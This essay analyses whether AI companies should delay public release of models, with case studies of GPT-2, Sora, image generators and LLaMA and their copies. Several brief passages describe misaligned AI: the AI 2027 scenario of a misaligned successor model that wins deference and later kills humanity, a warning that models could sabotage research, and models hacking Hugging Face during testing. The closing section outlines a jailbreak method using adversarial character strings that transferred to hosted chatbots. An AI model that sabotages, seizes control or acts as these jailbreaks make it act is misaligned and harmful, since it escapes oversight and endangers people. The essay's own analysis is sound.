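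In *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario, a model called Agent-4 fully automates AI research in late 2027 and builds a misaligned successor, Agent-5. By December the company's leaders and the government defer to Agent-5. One of its descendants kills off humanity in 2030, more than two years after people lost their chance to prevent it.

Delaying a model's public launch widens the gap between what the company has and what the public can use, because research inside the company doesn't slow down. If a company's best model improves by one point a month and the public always gets it six months late, the public is six points behind. If AI systems doing the research triple the pace, the same delay soon leaves the public 18 points behind. A wide gap leaves people outside the company with less idea of what is coming and gives more power to the few who have the newest model. Delay also postpones useful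 applications, such as tools that help people reason and coordinate, or that speed up safety research. In *AI 2027*, only the leading company and a few senior officials see the fastest progress, and this contributes to the failure to act.

METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had already made the point about internal use in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025). It warned that thieves could steal an unreleased model, staff could misuse it, or the model could sabotage research. It recommended tighter security, more disclosure and testing before widespread internal use, but did not call for faster release. An announcement alone also gives society some of what it needs. METR gives the example of an image generator that can produce convincing photographs of anything. People who know it exists can distrust suspicious pictures even if they have never used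 it. In this respect, announcing a model and holding it back is better than developing it in secret.

Giving a model only to selected outside safety researchers, policymakers or businesses brings some of the benefits of a public release, but the essay's guess is that it misses most of them, because wide use shows what a model can do and makes far more people aware of it. The case of Mythos only partly supports this. Anthropic announced it in April and gave it to a fixed set of companies, and the Stimson Center describes a media frenzy followed by an executive order on screening new models, so awareness spread without public access. People may not have understood the model well, though, since the same account describes the debate as close to panic.

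The author therefore advises companies not to delay public deployment unless they also slow development and internal use. For models nearly able to automate AI research, the author would even have companies release them to the public before using them for that research, reversing the usual order. The same reasoning makes the author wary of laws that attach duties to a public launch, such as California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a risk report before publicly deploying a frontier model. Making companies liable for harm could also discourage public release, because a model that only staff use seldom harms outsiders directly. The author thinks such policies may do more harm than good, but is far from confident.

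The advice fits the group's wider programme, which includes a proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo said it would be better if AI companies automated other people's jobs first and their own last. He would let other companies and countries catch up, which he expects to happen naturally if research is slower and more transparent. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the group's plan but welcomes its recommendation to limit the gap.

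### Misuse, rivals and the politics of slowing down

Releasing a model quickly also gives criminals access to it. The essay's author accepts that delaying the first models with a real chance of enabling a catastrophe would probably reduce misuse in the short term. Over roughly one to five years, the effect of delay is less clear, because public use teaches people about the risks and lets more defenders prepare. Over the longer term, delay is likely to be harmful if the worst weapons come from technologies that future superintelligences invent, because the outcome would then depend on how well society had handled AI in general. The effect may also differ by threat. Biological attacks are probably harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but training models to refuse dangerous requests hinders defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity.

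A company could instead keep its public models permanently behind the frontier, so that defenders always have better models than attackers. The author admits that this might be the best strategy against misuse in the near and medium term. But it would have major drawbacks, and the company would have to keep to it, because if a much stronger model then reached the public all at once, society would be less ready than if it had seen gradual improvement.

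The author regards faster AI research by rivals as plausibly the biggest drawback of quick release. Other laboratories can use a public model to automate their own research, or train on its outputs. That brings dangerous AI closer and shrinks the leader's advantage, which the leader might otherwise have used to work on safety. The author guesses that the benefits still outweigh this harm, and that companies can limit it by blocking the use of their models for frontier AI research, as Anthropic has begun to try. Such a block could also obstruct the outside safety research that public access is supposed to help. It also works only while the company hosts the model, so people who want the weights published can't rely on it much.

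Finally, delaying public releases might get companies and governments used to delay, which could lead them to slow internal use and development. The author thinks this is quite possible and asks only that people who support delay for this reason admit it, at least to themselves. This is a large concession, because it means delaying releases might be worthwhile even if the direct effect is harmful.

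### How much rests on forecasts

Some of what the essay assumes has already happened. Companies use models for months before the public gets them, and the failures OpenAI saw in its long-running model occurred during internal use. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test of their hacking ability, so a model can harm outsiders before its release.

The takeover argument also assumes that AI will soon carry out AI research largely by itself, that a misaligned model will pass its goals on, and that a better-informed public would act in time. No release so far has tested the last two assumptions. The first was still a forecast in July 2026, when Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. *AI 2027* can't provide the missing evidence. Its writers traded some plausibility for detail, Lifland explained in the AXRP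 podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), because a specific story can be worth working through even if it is unlikely to come true.

The delays the essay complains about were also fairly short. It counts a four-month delay for Mythos, although the public briefly had access to Fable 5, which runs on the same underlying model. GPT-5.6 was still restricted when the essay appeared, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) soon reported that the government had cleared it for a public launch on 9 July, thirteen days after the limited preview began. Thirteen days make little difference to how well society can prepare at an ordinary pace of progress, but they would matter a great deal if AI research were moving as fast as the essay's author expects.

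## What an announcement without a release does to other developers

Delaying a model's release prevents misuse only until somebody else offers an equivalent. The company may partly contribute to this by announcing the model, because every competitor then learns that such a model is possible. But an announcement can also hurt competitors if their customers decide to wait for the better product.

### How an announcement changes what others build

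An announcement makes copying less risky. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a laboratory would have to spend $8 million to try an unproven kind of video model, which would earn it $20 million if it worked. If the laboratory thinks the chance of success is 30 per cent, the expected return is $6 million, which is less than the cost, so it spends the money on something else. Then a competitor shows a minute of convincing video. The laboratory now thinks the chance is 80 per cent, which raises the expected return to $16 million, and the project looks worthwhile. If the competitor also explains roughly how its model works, the laboratory can skip some approaches that would have failed.

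The $20 million would be smaller if the competitor were already selling its model. Showing a model without selling it therefore especially encourages rivals to enter the market, because they learn that the idea works before anyone is selling a product based on it.

An announcement can also have the opposite effect, by drawing customers away from other developers' products. In 1986 the economists Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner analysed early announcements of products that become more useful as more people use them, such as computer systems. Some customers wait for the announced product instead of buying the one already on sale, which then gains fewer users and becomes less attractive to the next customers. An announcement can tip the market towards the new product in this way even when users as a group would have been better off without the announcement.

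Suppose five film studios need a video tool now and five more will need one in six months. A tool already on sale is worth $1,000 a month to each studio, plus $100 for every other studio that uses it, because studios share templates and hire each other's staff. In six months, another company will release a better tool, worth $1,400 a month plus the same $100 for every other studio that uses it. Once a studio has chosen a tool, it doesn't switch.

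If the second company keeps quiet, the first five studios buy the existing tool. A studio that arrives in month six can then get $1,500 a month from that tool and only $1,400 from the new one, which nobody uses yet. It and the later studios choose the old tool, and the better product fails. If the company instead announces its tool today and the first five studios wait, all ten end up with the new tool and each gets $2,300 a month, compared with $1,900 if they had all used the old one. By waiting, the first five each give up $8,400, which takes 21 months to recover, or $16,000, which takes 40 months, if the new tool arrives four months late. Either way, the rival loses the whole market because the first five studios waited for a product that did not yet exist.

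This works only if customers believe the announcement, expect others to wait too, and would find it expensive to switch later.

### The copies of GPT-2

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce its results. It hoped that withholding the larger versions would limit how many did so at first and give everyone else time to discuss what such models meant. The existence of copies therefore doesn't show that the plan failed.

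By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Nvidia had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters, more than five times as many as OpenAI's largest. Yet none of these groups had published a full-size model. Hugging Face decided not to release a large GPT-2 model, and the startup AI21 Labs released only a small version of its own text generator, about the size of models already available to download. Withholding GPT-2 did little to stop well-equipped groups from building an equivalent, but OpenAI's example seems to have influenced what they published.

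Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, was one of the people who copied GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that he had put in about 200 hours and spent €600 to €800 of his own money on cloud services. The expensive part was about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips, which Google gave him for free through a research programme. He planned to publish the full-size model on 1 July unless somebody convinced him not to.

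Leahy talked to OpenAI's staff for about an hour and still intended to publish. He changed his mind after talking to another safety researcher. He still thought GPT-2 itself was not very dangerous, but he expected somebody to build a truly dangerous model one day. He thought researchers should be in the habit of respecting each other's requests for delay before that happened.

GPT-2 was also harder to copy than its published description suggested, and Leahy's version turned out to be poor. On a standard set of Wikipedia articles, its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 43.79, compared with 18.67 for OpenAI's model. He suspected that it wrote worse text than the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He had used the right number of parameters and at least as much hardware as OpenAI, but he had not seen OpenAI's training code and had to guess several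 of the settings.

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, did better in August. *OpenGPT-2*, their paper with colleagues, reports that neither had worked on language models before. They started from the code for Grover, a similar model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, changed its training objective to match GPT-2's, and kept most of its settings. They rebuilt OpenAI's training data by collecting web pages linked in Reddit posts with more than three upvotes, then removed Wikipedia pages, near-duplicates and very short texts. The training would have cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, but Google again donated the computing. The model had similar perplexity to GPT-2 on most test sets, and the students published its weights.

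Like OpenAI, Grover's makers had held back their largest versions, but their published code gave the Brown students the tested settings that Leahy lacked. Other laboratories' publications can therefore undo much of the effect of withholding a model.

MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) collected reactions at the end of August. Cohen argued that withholding GPT-2 slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying, because large language models were the best tools for spotting text written by such models. He was partly right, since OpenAI reported when it released the full model in November that detectors worked better if they had trained on larger models' outputs. However, OpenAI had published samples of the largest model's writing in May, so outsiders could already train a detector on those. They couldn't fine-tune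 the model itself and check whether their detectors still worked, as OpenAI's partners at the University of Texas could.

Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release was not particularly useful because the work was so easy to replicate, though it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". His complaint matters here because so many people learned from the fanfare that GPT-2 was worth copying. His own institute had staged the release of Grover with much less fanfare.

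The Brown students' replication of GPT-2 was public for about eleven weeks before OpenAI released its own model, which soon made the replication redundant. Their dataset stayed in use much longer. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported that people were still downloading it close to 500,000 times a month. OpenAI never published its own training data, so the replication gave other researchers a dataset that a prompt release of GPT-2 would not have.

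### Sora's ten months between preview and release

OpenAI announced Sora, a model that turns a written description into video, on 15 February 2024. The company showed clips up to a minute long, far longer than most people had seen from such a model. The public could not use Sora until 9 December, 298 days later.

On the day of the announcement, OpenAI also published a technical report, OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024). It left out the details of the model and how OpenAI had implemented it, but it described the main steps:

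1. A network compresses each training video into a much smaller set of numbers.
2. The system cuts the compressed video into patches. Each patch covers a small area of the picture for a short time, and plays the part that a piece of a word plays in a language model.
3. OpenAI adds random noise to the patches and trains a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the clean versions.
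4. To make a new video, the trained model starts from pure noise and cleans it up under the guidance of a written description. A decoder then turns the patches back into a picture.

Researchers call this design a diffusion transformer. The report also gave practical advice. OpenAI had trained on videos in their original shapes instead of cropping them to squares, which improved the framing of the results. It had also trained a separate model to write detailed captions for the training videos, which helped Sora follow instructions. The report showed the same clips at several stages of training, and they looked much better as the computing power increased.

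That last demonstration may have been the most valuable to competitors, because it showed them what to spend money on. When the American video tools company Runway presented its next model in June, Tom's Guide's *Runway unveils Gen-3* (2024) cited the importance of scale as one of the lessons learned from Sora.

By then other companies had begun to open their models. Kuaishou, which runs a Chinese short-video platform, introduced Kling on 6 June. TechNode (2024) described an invitation-only test inside the company's video-editing app, but access soon widened. Yang (2024), a technology journalist, tried Kling within two weeks and noted that Sora was still closed after four months. According to The Decoder (2024), a web version followed in July. It required a Chinese phone number at first, but Kuaishou later opened the service to users abroad.

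The startup Luma launched Dream Machine on 12 June and let anyone try it for free. Runway showed Gen-3 Alpha on 17 June and opened it to all paying customers on 1 July, so it also made people wait, but only for fourteen days. The Decoder's *Runway's Sora competitor Gen-3 Alpha now available* gives a starting price of $15 a month, which bought about a minute of video.

In *The Dawn of Video Generation*, published in October, Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) listed closed video models from eight companies that people could use. They generated more than 8,000 clips to compare these with open models, but had to leave out Sora because they could see only the clips OpenAI had chosen to publish. Most of the rivals made clips of four to ten seconds, whereas OpenAI had shown a minute-long clip. Nobody outside OpenAI and its testers could tell whether Kling was as good as Sora, but the comparison mattered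 little to customers who needed a video model in July, because they couldn't use Sora.

Many people evidently did not wait for Sora. Luma's Dream Machine had more than 25 million registered users six months after its launch, according to a December press release from Amazon (2024). That is Luma's own figure, and many of those users may have made one clip and never come back. But the announcement of Sora clearly didn't freeze the market in the way Farrell and Saloner's account would allow, probably because users would lose little by switching later. A designer could pay Runway for July and OpenAI for December. The announcement may have had a stronger effect on a film studio planning to rebuild its whole production process around one tool, though there seem to be no figures on this.

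OpenAI's announcement of Sora interested people in AI video, but OpenAI didn't release the model, which left competitors to serve them. When Luma launched Dream Machine, VentureBeat suggested that open access could give Luma a head start in building a community of creators and developers.

In December, OpenAI released a different version of Sora from the one it had shown in February. OpenAI's *Sora is here* (2024) introduced this version as Sora Turbo, which was significantly faster. It made clips of up to 20 seconds, a third of the length that had excited people. The cheaper subscription covered up to 50 low-resolution videos a month. OpenAI restricted uploads of images of people while it worked on protections against deepfakes, and did not yet offer Sora in the United Kingdom, Switzerland or the European Economic Area.

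This makes Sora a poor test of holding a model back for safety. OpenAI used the time to have outside experts look for ways to misuse the model, but it also needed a version it could afford to run for the public, and it was still trying to bring the cost down in December. The February model may have been too slow and expensive to sell, in which case the gap between announcement and release was mostly the result of announcing early.

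### Rebuilding Sora from its description

*Sora* (2024), an academic review published the same month OpenAI announced the model, pieced together a likely design from OpenAI's report and older papers. It expressed the hope that researchers would jointly build an open version. Two groups started building open versions in March 2024. The company HPC-AI Tech named its project Open-Sora, and a group at Peking University named theirs Open-Sora-Plan.

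*Open-Sora* (Zheng, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes three versions of a video generator that HPC-AI Tech produced between March and June. Version 1.2 had 1.1 billion parameters and could make clips of up to 16 seconds. The team trained it on 30 million video clips, about 80,000 hours of footage, all from collections available to others. They started with PixArt, an open image generator already trained to depict things, and roughly doubled its parameters by adding parts that relate each frame to the frames before and after it.

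Training took about 35,000 hours on H100 chips, or roughly two weeks on 96 of them. HPC-AI Tech did not give a cost for this version, but it later calculated the cost of version 2.0 at $2 an hour for each H200, a newer chip. At that rate, training version 1.2 would have cost about $70,000. Renting an H100 may well have cost more in early 2024, and at $3 an hour the total would have been $105,000. A small company or a well-funded university group could afford either amount.

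Zheng and colleagues say that they reproduced nearly all the techniques in OpenAI's report. The quality was harder to reproduce. Version 1.2 scored 79.76 per cent on VBench, an automated test that rates short clips for picture quality and for how well they match the description. This was the highest score among the ten open models and versions that Zheng and colleagues listed. But when Zeng and colleagues looked at clips that autumn, they found the closed models' pictures and movement significantly better than those of any open model. Among the open models, they preferred CogVideoX-5B, which the Chinese company Zhipu had published in August.

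The Peking University group had to work out how a video model should relate each patch to the others, which OpenAI's report had not explained. The method that takes the least computation compares patches within one frame, then compares patches at the same spot in different frames. It handles movement badly, since a running dog doesn't stay at the same spot. Comparing every patch with every other works better, but the computation grows with the square of the number of patches. *Open-Sora Plan* (2024) describes a compromise in which each layer compares only a fraction of the patches, and successive layers use different selections so that information still spreads quickly across the whole clip. If each comparison includes a quarter of the patches, this step takes about a quarter of the computation. The group published the method along with its code and weights. Because OpenAI did not publish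 the details, outsiders did some original research and also repeated a good deal of work.

HPC-AI Tech finished a much stronger model, Open-Sora 2.0, in March 2025. *Open-Sora 2.0* (2026) gives a full breakdown of the cost.

| | Open-Sora 1.2 | Open-Sora 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.1 billion | About 11 billion |
| Image model it started from | PixArt | Flux |
| Training clips | 30 million | 70 million in the first stage, then smaller selections |
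| Chip hours | 35,000 (H100) | 99,840 (H200) |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $70,000 | $199,680 |
| Longest clip | 16 seconds | About 5 seconds, with better pictures |

The $200,000 covers one successful training run. It leaves out salaries, failed experiments and data collection. It also leaves out what Black Forest Labs had spent on Flux, and what Tencent had spent on the video compression network that Open-Sora 2.0 borrowed. A group without those free parts would have paid far more.

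Ten professional evaluators compared clips from Open-Sora 2.0 with clips from other models, without knowing which model had made each one. Each model had one attempt at each of 100 written descriptions. The evaluators preferred Open-Sora 2.0 to leading models, including Runway's Gen-3 Alpha and Luma's Ray2, on at least two of three criteria: picture quality, movement and faithfulness to the description. The comparison with Sora itself used VBench, an automated benchmark, on which the gap shrank from 4.52 per cent for version 1.2 to 0.69 per cent for version 2.0. HPC-AI Tech ran these tests on its own model, and an automated score can miss flaws that any viewer would notice. Still, a model that cost a few hundred thousand dollars was at least competing with commercial ones.

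However, it arrived three months after OpenAI opened Sora to the public. The whole time OpenAI withheld Sora, the serious competition came from companies that kept their own weights private. By the summer of 2024, people could get a video generator without OpenAI, but they had to wait much longer for one of comparable quality that they could download and modify.

### Whether the rivals would have come anyway

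Most of the ideas behind Sora were public before OpenAI announced it. The education company DeepLearning.AI noted at the time, in *Generated Video Gets Real(er)*, that researchers had already used diffusion transformers for images and that a recent paper had used them for video. Latte, another video diffusion transformer, came out in January 2024, a month before the announcement. Both Open-Sora projects began from Latte's code, according to Zeng and colleagues. Runway and Pika were also already selling video generators when Sora was announced.

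Kling's timing also suggests that Kuaishou started work before February. The model appeared 112 days after the announcement. A prepared company could train a model in that time, given that HPC-AI Tech needed only two weeks of computing for version 1.2, but Kuaishou also had to gather and caption the videos, run experiments and build a product. Runway and Luma opened their models within four weeks of Kling, which also suggests that all three projects were already under way when the announcement came.

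Developers of the open projects acknowledge that Sora's announcement affected their work. *Open-Sora Plan* credits OpenAI's report with shocking the field and pointing out a promising method. Zheng and colleagues followed the report when they redesigned their compression network and decided to train on videos of many shapes. *Open-Sora 2.0* describes a year in which one developer after another tried to reach "Sora-level" quality. Strong rivals would probably have arrived without the announcement, perhaps some months later and with more variety in their designs, though this is a guess that can't be tested.

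The announcement of Sora, rather than the decision to withhold it, encouraged competitors to copy it. If OpenAI had released Sora in February, competitors would have had the same proof that it worked, plus an unlimited supply of clips to study and perhaps train on, so withholding it probably slowed them down slightly. If OpenAI had said nothing until December, competitors would have had less evidence to work from, but the public would have had no warning that convincing artificial video was coming.

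A company can get some of both benefits by showing what a model does without explaining how. OpenAI did this with GPT-4 in 2023, when its technical report gave neither the model's size nor its training method. Competitors still learn that the result is achievable, which may be the more important part, but they have to work out the method themselves. Outside researchers also learn less about the model, so this approach works better for warning people about a danger than for getting their help in studying it.

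### Leaked weights

A leak gives outsiders the original model without any of this work. The Stable Diffusion leak, twelve days after the hosted release, changed little because Stability AI had planned to publish the weights anyway. The leak of Meta's language model LLaMA was more serious. Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 and sent the weights only to researchers whose applications it had approved. A week later somebody posted them for anyone to download, and people who had never applied were soon running the model on their own machines.

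OpenAI also let outsiders study the full GPT-2 before its release, but it worked with four institutions and, Solaiman and colleagues explain, sometimes let them sample the model's text securely instead of giving them the weights. If each recipient of the weights has a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking them, independently of the others, the chance of a leak is about 2 per cent with four recipients and about 92 per cent with 500. A company that wants hundreds of outsiders to test a model before release therefore has to keep it on its own servers or accept that the weights will probably leak.

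A leaked model comes without a licence, so a leak can give bad actors most of what they would get from open weights while denying honest firms part of the benefit.

### How long the lead lasts

The table shows the number of days from each announcement until outsiders could use a credible equivalent. The rivals in the Sora rows did the same job as Sora and attracted users, but the only measured comparison with Sora here is for Open-Sora 2.0.

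| Model and date of announcement | What outsiders could use | Days after announcement | Developer's own release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 14 February 2019 | Brown University's copy, as downloadable weights | About 190 | Full weights after 264 days |
| LLaMA, 24 February 2023 | The leaked original | 7 | Approved researchers only |
| Sora, 15 February 2024 | Kling, for its first test users | 112 | Hosted access after 298 days |
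| Sora | Dream Machine, for anyone | 118 | As above |
| Sora | Gen-3 Alpha, for paying customers | 137 | As above |
| Sora | Open-Sora 2.0, as downloadable weights | About 390 | As above |

These cases are famous partly because someone caught up, so they make copying look faster than it usually is. GPT-3 took longer to match. OpenAI described it in May 2020, and researchers couldn't get the weights of a comparable model until Meta released OPT-175B nearly two years later. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, and few organisations could afford to train a model that large, even if they knew the method.

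The gap has narrowed since then. The AISI analysis from 2026 found open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones. It is the most useful recent estimate, though it covers only hacking ability. AISI counts from the day a closed model comes out, so any delay between announcement and release adds to the wait. If a company announces a model and opens an API three months later, a lag of four to seven months puts the first open-weight equivalent seven to ten months after the announcement.

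That calculation assumes that rivals make no progress towards matching the model during the three months. They may use the time to start copying what they have seen, which would shorten the lag. But developers of open models sometimes train on the outputs of closed ones, which they can't do until outsiders have access. AISI's figures don't separate these effects.

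## What outsiders build from an app, an API and downloadable weights

The long wait for an open-weight equivalent matters only to people who need to run or change a model themselves. Someone who wants help writing letters can use the hosted original as soon as it becomes available. How much a delay hurts outsiders therefore depends on what they want to build and whether the access they eventually get lets them build it.

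### What each kind of access allows

People with an app can use what the model produces, such as illustrations or translations. They also learn how to get good results and teach others to do the same. In July 2022, while most people were still waiting for OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, an early user, Guy Parsons, published a free book on writing prompts for it.

The simplest product programmers build on an API is a wrapper, which adds instructions to a customer's request, sends it to somebody else's model and displays the answer. Researchers can also use an API to run thousands of tests automatically. Solaiman gives the example of EleutherAI, a research collective, whose testing software helped outsiders work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models on OpenAI's API.

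Other projects need the weights. The table covers a hypothetical company that opens an app and an API six months after announcing a model and never publishes the weights.

| What an outsider wants to make | Access needed | Effect of the late hosted release |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures, text, guides to prompting | App | Six months late |
| A product that calls the model | API | Six months late |
| A version trained on the outsider's own examples | Weights, or an API with fine-tuning | Six months late if the company offers fine-tuning, otherwise impossible |
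| Adapters to share with others, merged models | Weights | Impossible |
| A compressed version, or a tool that works offline | Weights | Impossible |
| Research on the model's internal workings | Weights | Impossible without the company's help |

When outsiders can't do some work on a model because its weights are unreleased, they can do it on another model whose weights are public, so their loss depends on how much worse the other model is. A project that is only postponed may never happen if its developer runs out of money or a competitor wins the customers first.

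### Three image generators from 2022

Between April and August 2022, three organisations announced image generators and released them in very different ways.

Google announced Imagen in May but released neither the code nor a public demonstration. Google Research's *Imagen* explains that the company was worried about misuse and its training data, part of which came from a collection known to contain pornography and racist slurs. Outsiders could read a paper about the model and look at pictures Google had chosen.

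OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 on 6 April and at first admitted only 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. From May, it let in 1,000 more each week (OpenAI, 2022). In July, it began inviting a million people from its waiting list and selling extra requests at $15 for 115 (OpenAI, *DALL·E now available in beta*, 2022). It dropped the waiting list on 28 September and opened a public API on 3 November, 211 days after the announcement.

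The third model was Stable Diffusion, which the startup Stability AI developed with the company Runway and researchers in Munich. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* first offered the weights to approved researchers. On 22 August, Stability AI published them for everybody. It also ran a hosted version, which the programmer Simon Willison recommended that day in *Stable Diffusion Public Release* (2022) as the way to try the model.

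About a week later, in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (2022), Willison listed what people were already doing with the model. Many were using img2img, which starts from a picture the user supplies, with some noise added, instead of from pure random noise, so the result keeps the original composition. One person turned a few flat coloured shapes into a detailed city under a glass dome. Another put a clip from Disney's *Aladdin* through the process frame by frame and got a crude 3D version. Stability AI's own website did not offer img2img yet. Somebody else was building a Photoshop plugin, and there were already instructions for running the model on a Mac.

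#### How outsiders used Google's method without Google's model

In August 2022, researchers at Google and Boston University described DreamBooth, a way to teach an image generator about one particular thing, which they call personalisation (Ruiz et al., 2023). A user supplies a few photographs of, say, a pet dog. The method trains the model further on these photographs and ties them to a rarely used word. It also trains the model on ordinary dogs so that the model doesn't make every dog look like the pet. The user can then ask for a picture of that dog in a spacesuit.

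The researchers had developed DreamBooth on Imagen, which nobody outside Google could fine-tune. A programmer called XavierXiao gave this as the reason for rebuilding the method on Stable Diffusion (*Dreambooth Stable Diffusion*, 2022). XavierXiao adapted existing code for textual inversion, a simpler method that teaches the model a new word without changing the rest of it. The first versions of DreamBooth for Stable Diffusion needed very powerful hardware, but The Decoder reported that optimised ones could run on graphics cards with 10 gigabytes of memory, which some people already had for gaming.

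So Google's research reached the public through another company's model. DALL·E 2's users could not apply Google's fine-tuning method, because OpenAI did not offer fine-tuning for that model. Imagen's design spread in a similar way. Google had found that enlarging the part of the model that processes the text description improved pictures more than enlarging the part that generates them. In 2023 Stability AI released DeepFloyd IF, an image generator that closely followed Imagen's published design.

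#### Tools that build on each other

Soon after Stable Diffusion's release, a pseudonymous programmer called AUTOMATIC1111 published a free program for running it on a home computer through a web page. Others wrote extensions, and the program became the usual way to use the model at home. In December 2022 Simo Ryu fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with LoRA, a method Microsoft researchers had invented for language models. People could now share a drawing style as a file of a few megabytes instead of about four gigabytes. Some used these files to imitate living illustrators or real people without their consent.

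ControlNet, which Lvmin Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University published in February 2023, let users control the layout of a picture. It copies about half of Stable Diffusion's image network and trains the copy to follow an extra picture, such as an outline or a posed stick figure. The original weights stay frozen, and the connections from the copy to the original start at zero, so the copy has no effect at first and can't spoil what the model has already learned. Nobody could build this through an ordinary API, because it requires copying the weights and adding signals in the middle of the model's calculations.

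ComfyUI, the node-based tool, appeared in January 2023 and made it easier to combine such pieces. A user could join one person's watercolour adapter to another's ControlNet in a diagram drawn by a third. The pieces worked together because they all attached to the same weights. Video models such as Wan and LTX later gained similar collections of adapters and diagrams.

#### What DALL·E's users got instead

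DALL·E 2's API led to products for people who would never install image-generation software. OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) named three early customers. Microsoft put the model into its design program and its Bing search engine, CALA used it for fashion design, and Mixtiles sold framed pictures made with it. Feedback from users of the app inspired Outpainting, which extends a picture beyond its original edges. OpenAI had to build that feature, whereas anybody could write new features for Stable Diffusion.

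DALL·E was growing fast when OpenAI dropped the waiting list. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) reported 1.5 million active users making two million images a day, and five weeks later the company gave figures twice as high. A commenter quoted in *DALL-E Now Available Without Waitlist* (2022) thought DALL·E had "missed the boat", which was true for hobbyists who wanted to modify a model.

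OpenAI opened DALL·E to everyone 37 days after Stability AI published its weights. OpenAI said better filters had made this possible. Competition may have hurried the decision, but the timing is consistent with either explanation.

OpenAI removed DALL·E 2 from its API on 12 May 2026. Around that time, Gino told other users of MIT App Inventor, a tool for beginners to make phone apps, that an image-making app from 2025 had stopped working, probably for this reason (*DALL-E closed May 12th 2026*). OpenAI's *Deprecation Reminder* had suggested two replacements, including gpt-image-1-mini. Three weeks after the shutdown, OpenAI announced that it would also retire gpt-image-1-mini on 1 December, so developers who had chosen it would have to switch models twice in seven months.

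#### How much the comparison proves

The three models differed in more than whether their weights were published, but image quality probably doesn't explain why outsiders built so much more on Stable Diffusion. In Google's own tests, people preferred Imagen's pictures to those of DALL·E 2 and of an earlier model that Stable Diffusion's developers built on, yet Imagen led to the fewest tools.

How many outsiders can use downloadable weights depends partly on the model's size. Stable Diffusion fitted in a file of about 4.2 gigabytes. The part of Imagen that processes text descriptions takes up about nine gigabytes, not counting the parts that generate images. If Google had published Imagen's weights, far fewer people could have run it at home than could run Stable Diffusion. Something similar happened with BLOOM, a language model whose makers published its weights in July 2022. It has 176 billion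 parameters and needs about 350 gigabytes of memory, and no hobby comparable to Stable Diffusion's grew up around it.

Stable Diffusion's licence also allowed commercial use, with some restrictions. Later evidence suggests that hobbyists care less about commercial rights than companies do. In 2024 the German startup Black Forest Labs published the weights of two versions of its FLUX.1 image generator. The better version, FLUX.1-dev, had a restrictive licence that limited commercial use. Almost anybody could use the faster version, FLUX.1-schnell, for any purpose. Yet by 2025 FLUX.1-dev had more derivatives on Hugging Face than any other model of any kind.

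Stable Diffusion also came last, after four months in which DALL·E 2 had made people want an image generator that most of them couldn't use. The same weights might have attracted less attention in March, before DALL·E 2 was announced.

These differences make it hard to say how much of Stable Diffusion's popularity came from its open weights. But DreamBooth, ControlNet and shared adapters all required access to a model's weights, so outsiders could not have built them on DALL·E 2, however long they waited.

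### From GPT-3's customers to LLaMA's descendants

The history of language models is similar, although the API came first. Nine months after OpenAI began its private trial of GPT-3 in June 2020, it reported that more than 300 applications were using the model and producing 4.5 billion words a day. They included AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that generated its story as the player went along, and several tools for writing advertisements. OpenAI ended the API's waiting list in November 2021, 17 months after the trial began.

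These businesses depended on a supplier that could also compete with them. Investors valued Jasper, which sold marketing text written largely by GPT-3, at $1.5 billion in October 2022. Six weeks later OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which did much of the same work for free, and Jasper laid off staff the following summer. Still, the API had let a small company reach a large market without spending the millions of dollars that training its own model would have cost in 2021.

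Most hobbyists got the weights of Meta's LLaMA through the leak. About a week after the leak, on 10 March 2023, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program that ran the model on a MacBook. Quantizing the weights to 4 bits shrank the smallest LLaMA from about fourteen gigabytes to four. The program also ran on ordinary processors, without the specialised chips and bulky software that language models usually needed.

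Three days later, researchers at Stanford presented Alpaca. LLaMA could continue a piece of text but was poor at following instructions. The Stanford group started with 175 examples of instructions and good answers written by people, and had one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models produce 52,000 more like them for less than $500. Fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on the examples took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100. When the researchers compared answers from Alpaca and the OpenAI model without knowing which was which, they preferred Alpaca's 90 times and OpenAI's 89 times. The test was small. Alpaca also often made things up, which was part of the reason the group took its public demonstration offline within days.

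Alpaca needed both LLaMA's weights and OpenAI's API, which generated its training examples. Hosted models can therefore contribute to open ecosystems even against their owners' wishes. OpenAI's terms forbade customers to build competing models from its outputs, and Meta's licence forbade commercial use. Hobbyists could ignore both rules more easily than companies could.

LLaMA's descendants also helped researchers study closed models. In July 2023, a group led by Carnegie Mellon University researchers looked for strings of odd characters that would make chatbots answer harmful requests. With the weights of Vicuna, another fine-tuned LLaMA, the group could calculate how changing each character would affect the chance that the model complied. Searching through an API involves much more guesswork because it normally returns only the answer. Some of the strings also worked on ChatGPT and other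 hosted chatbots, so the companies that owned them learned of the weakness from this research.

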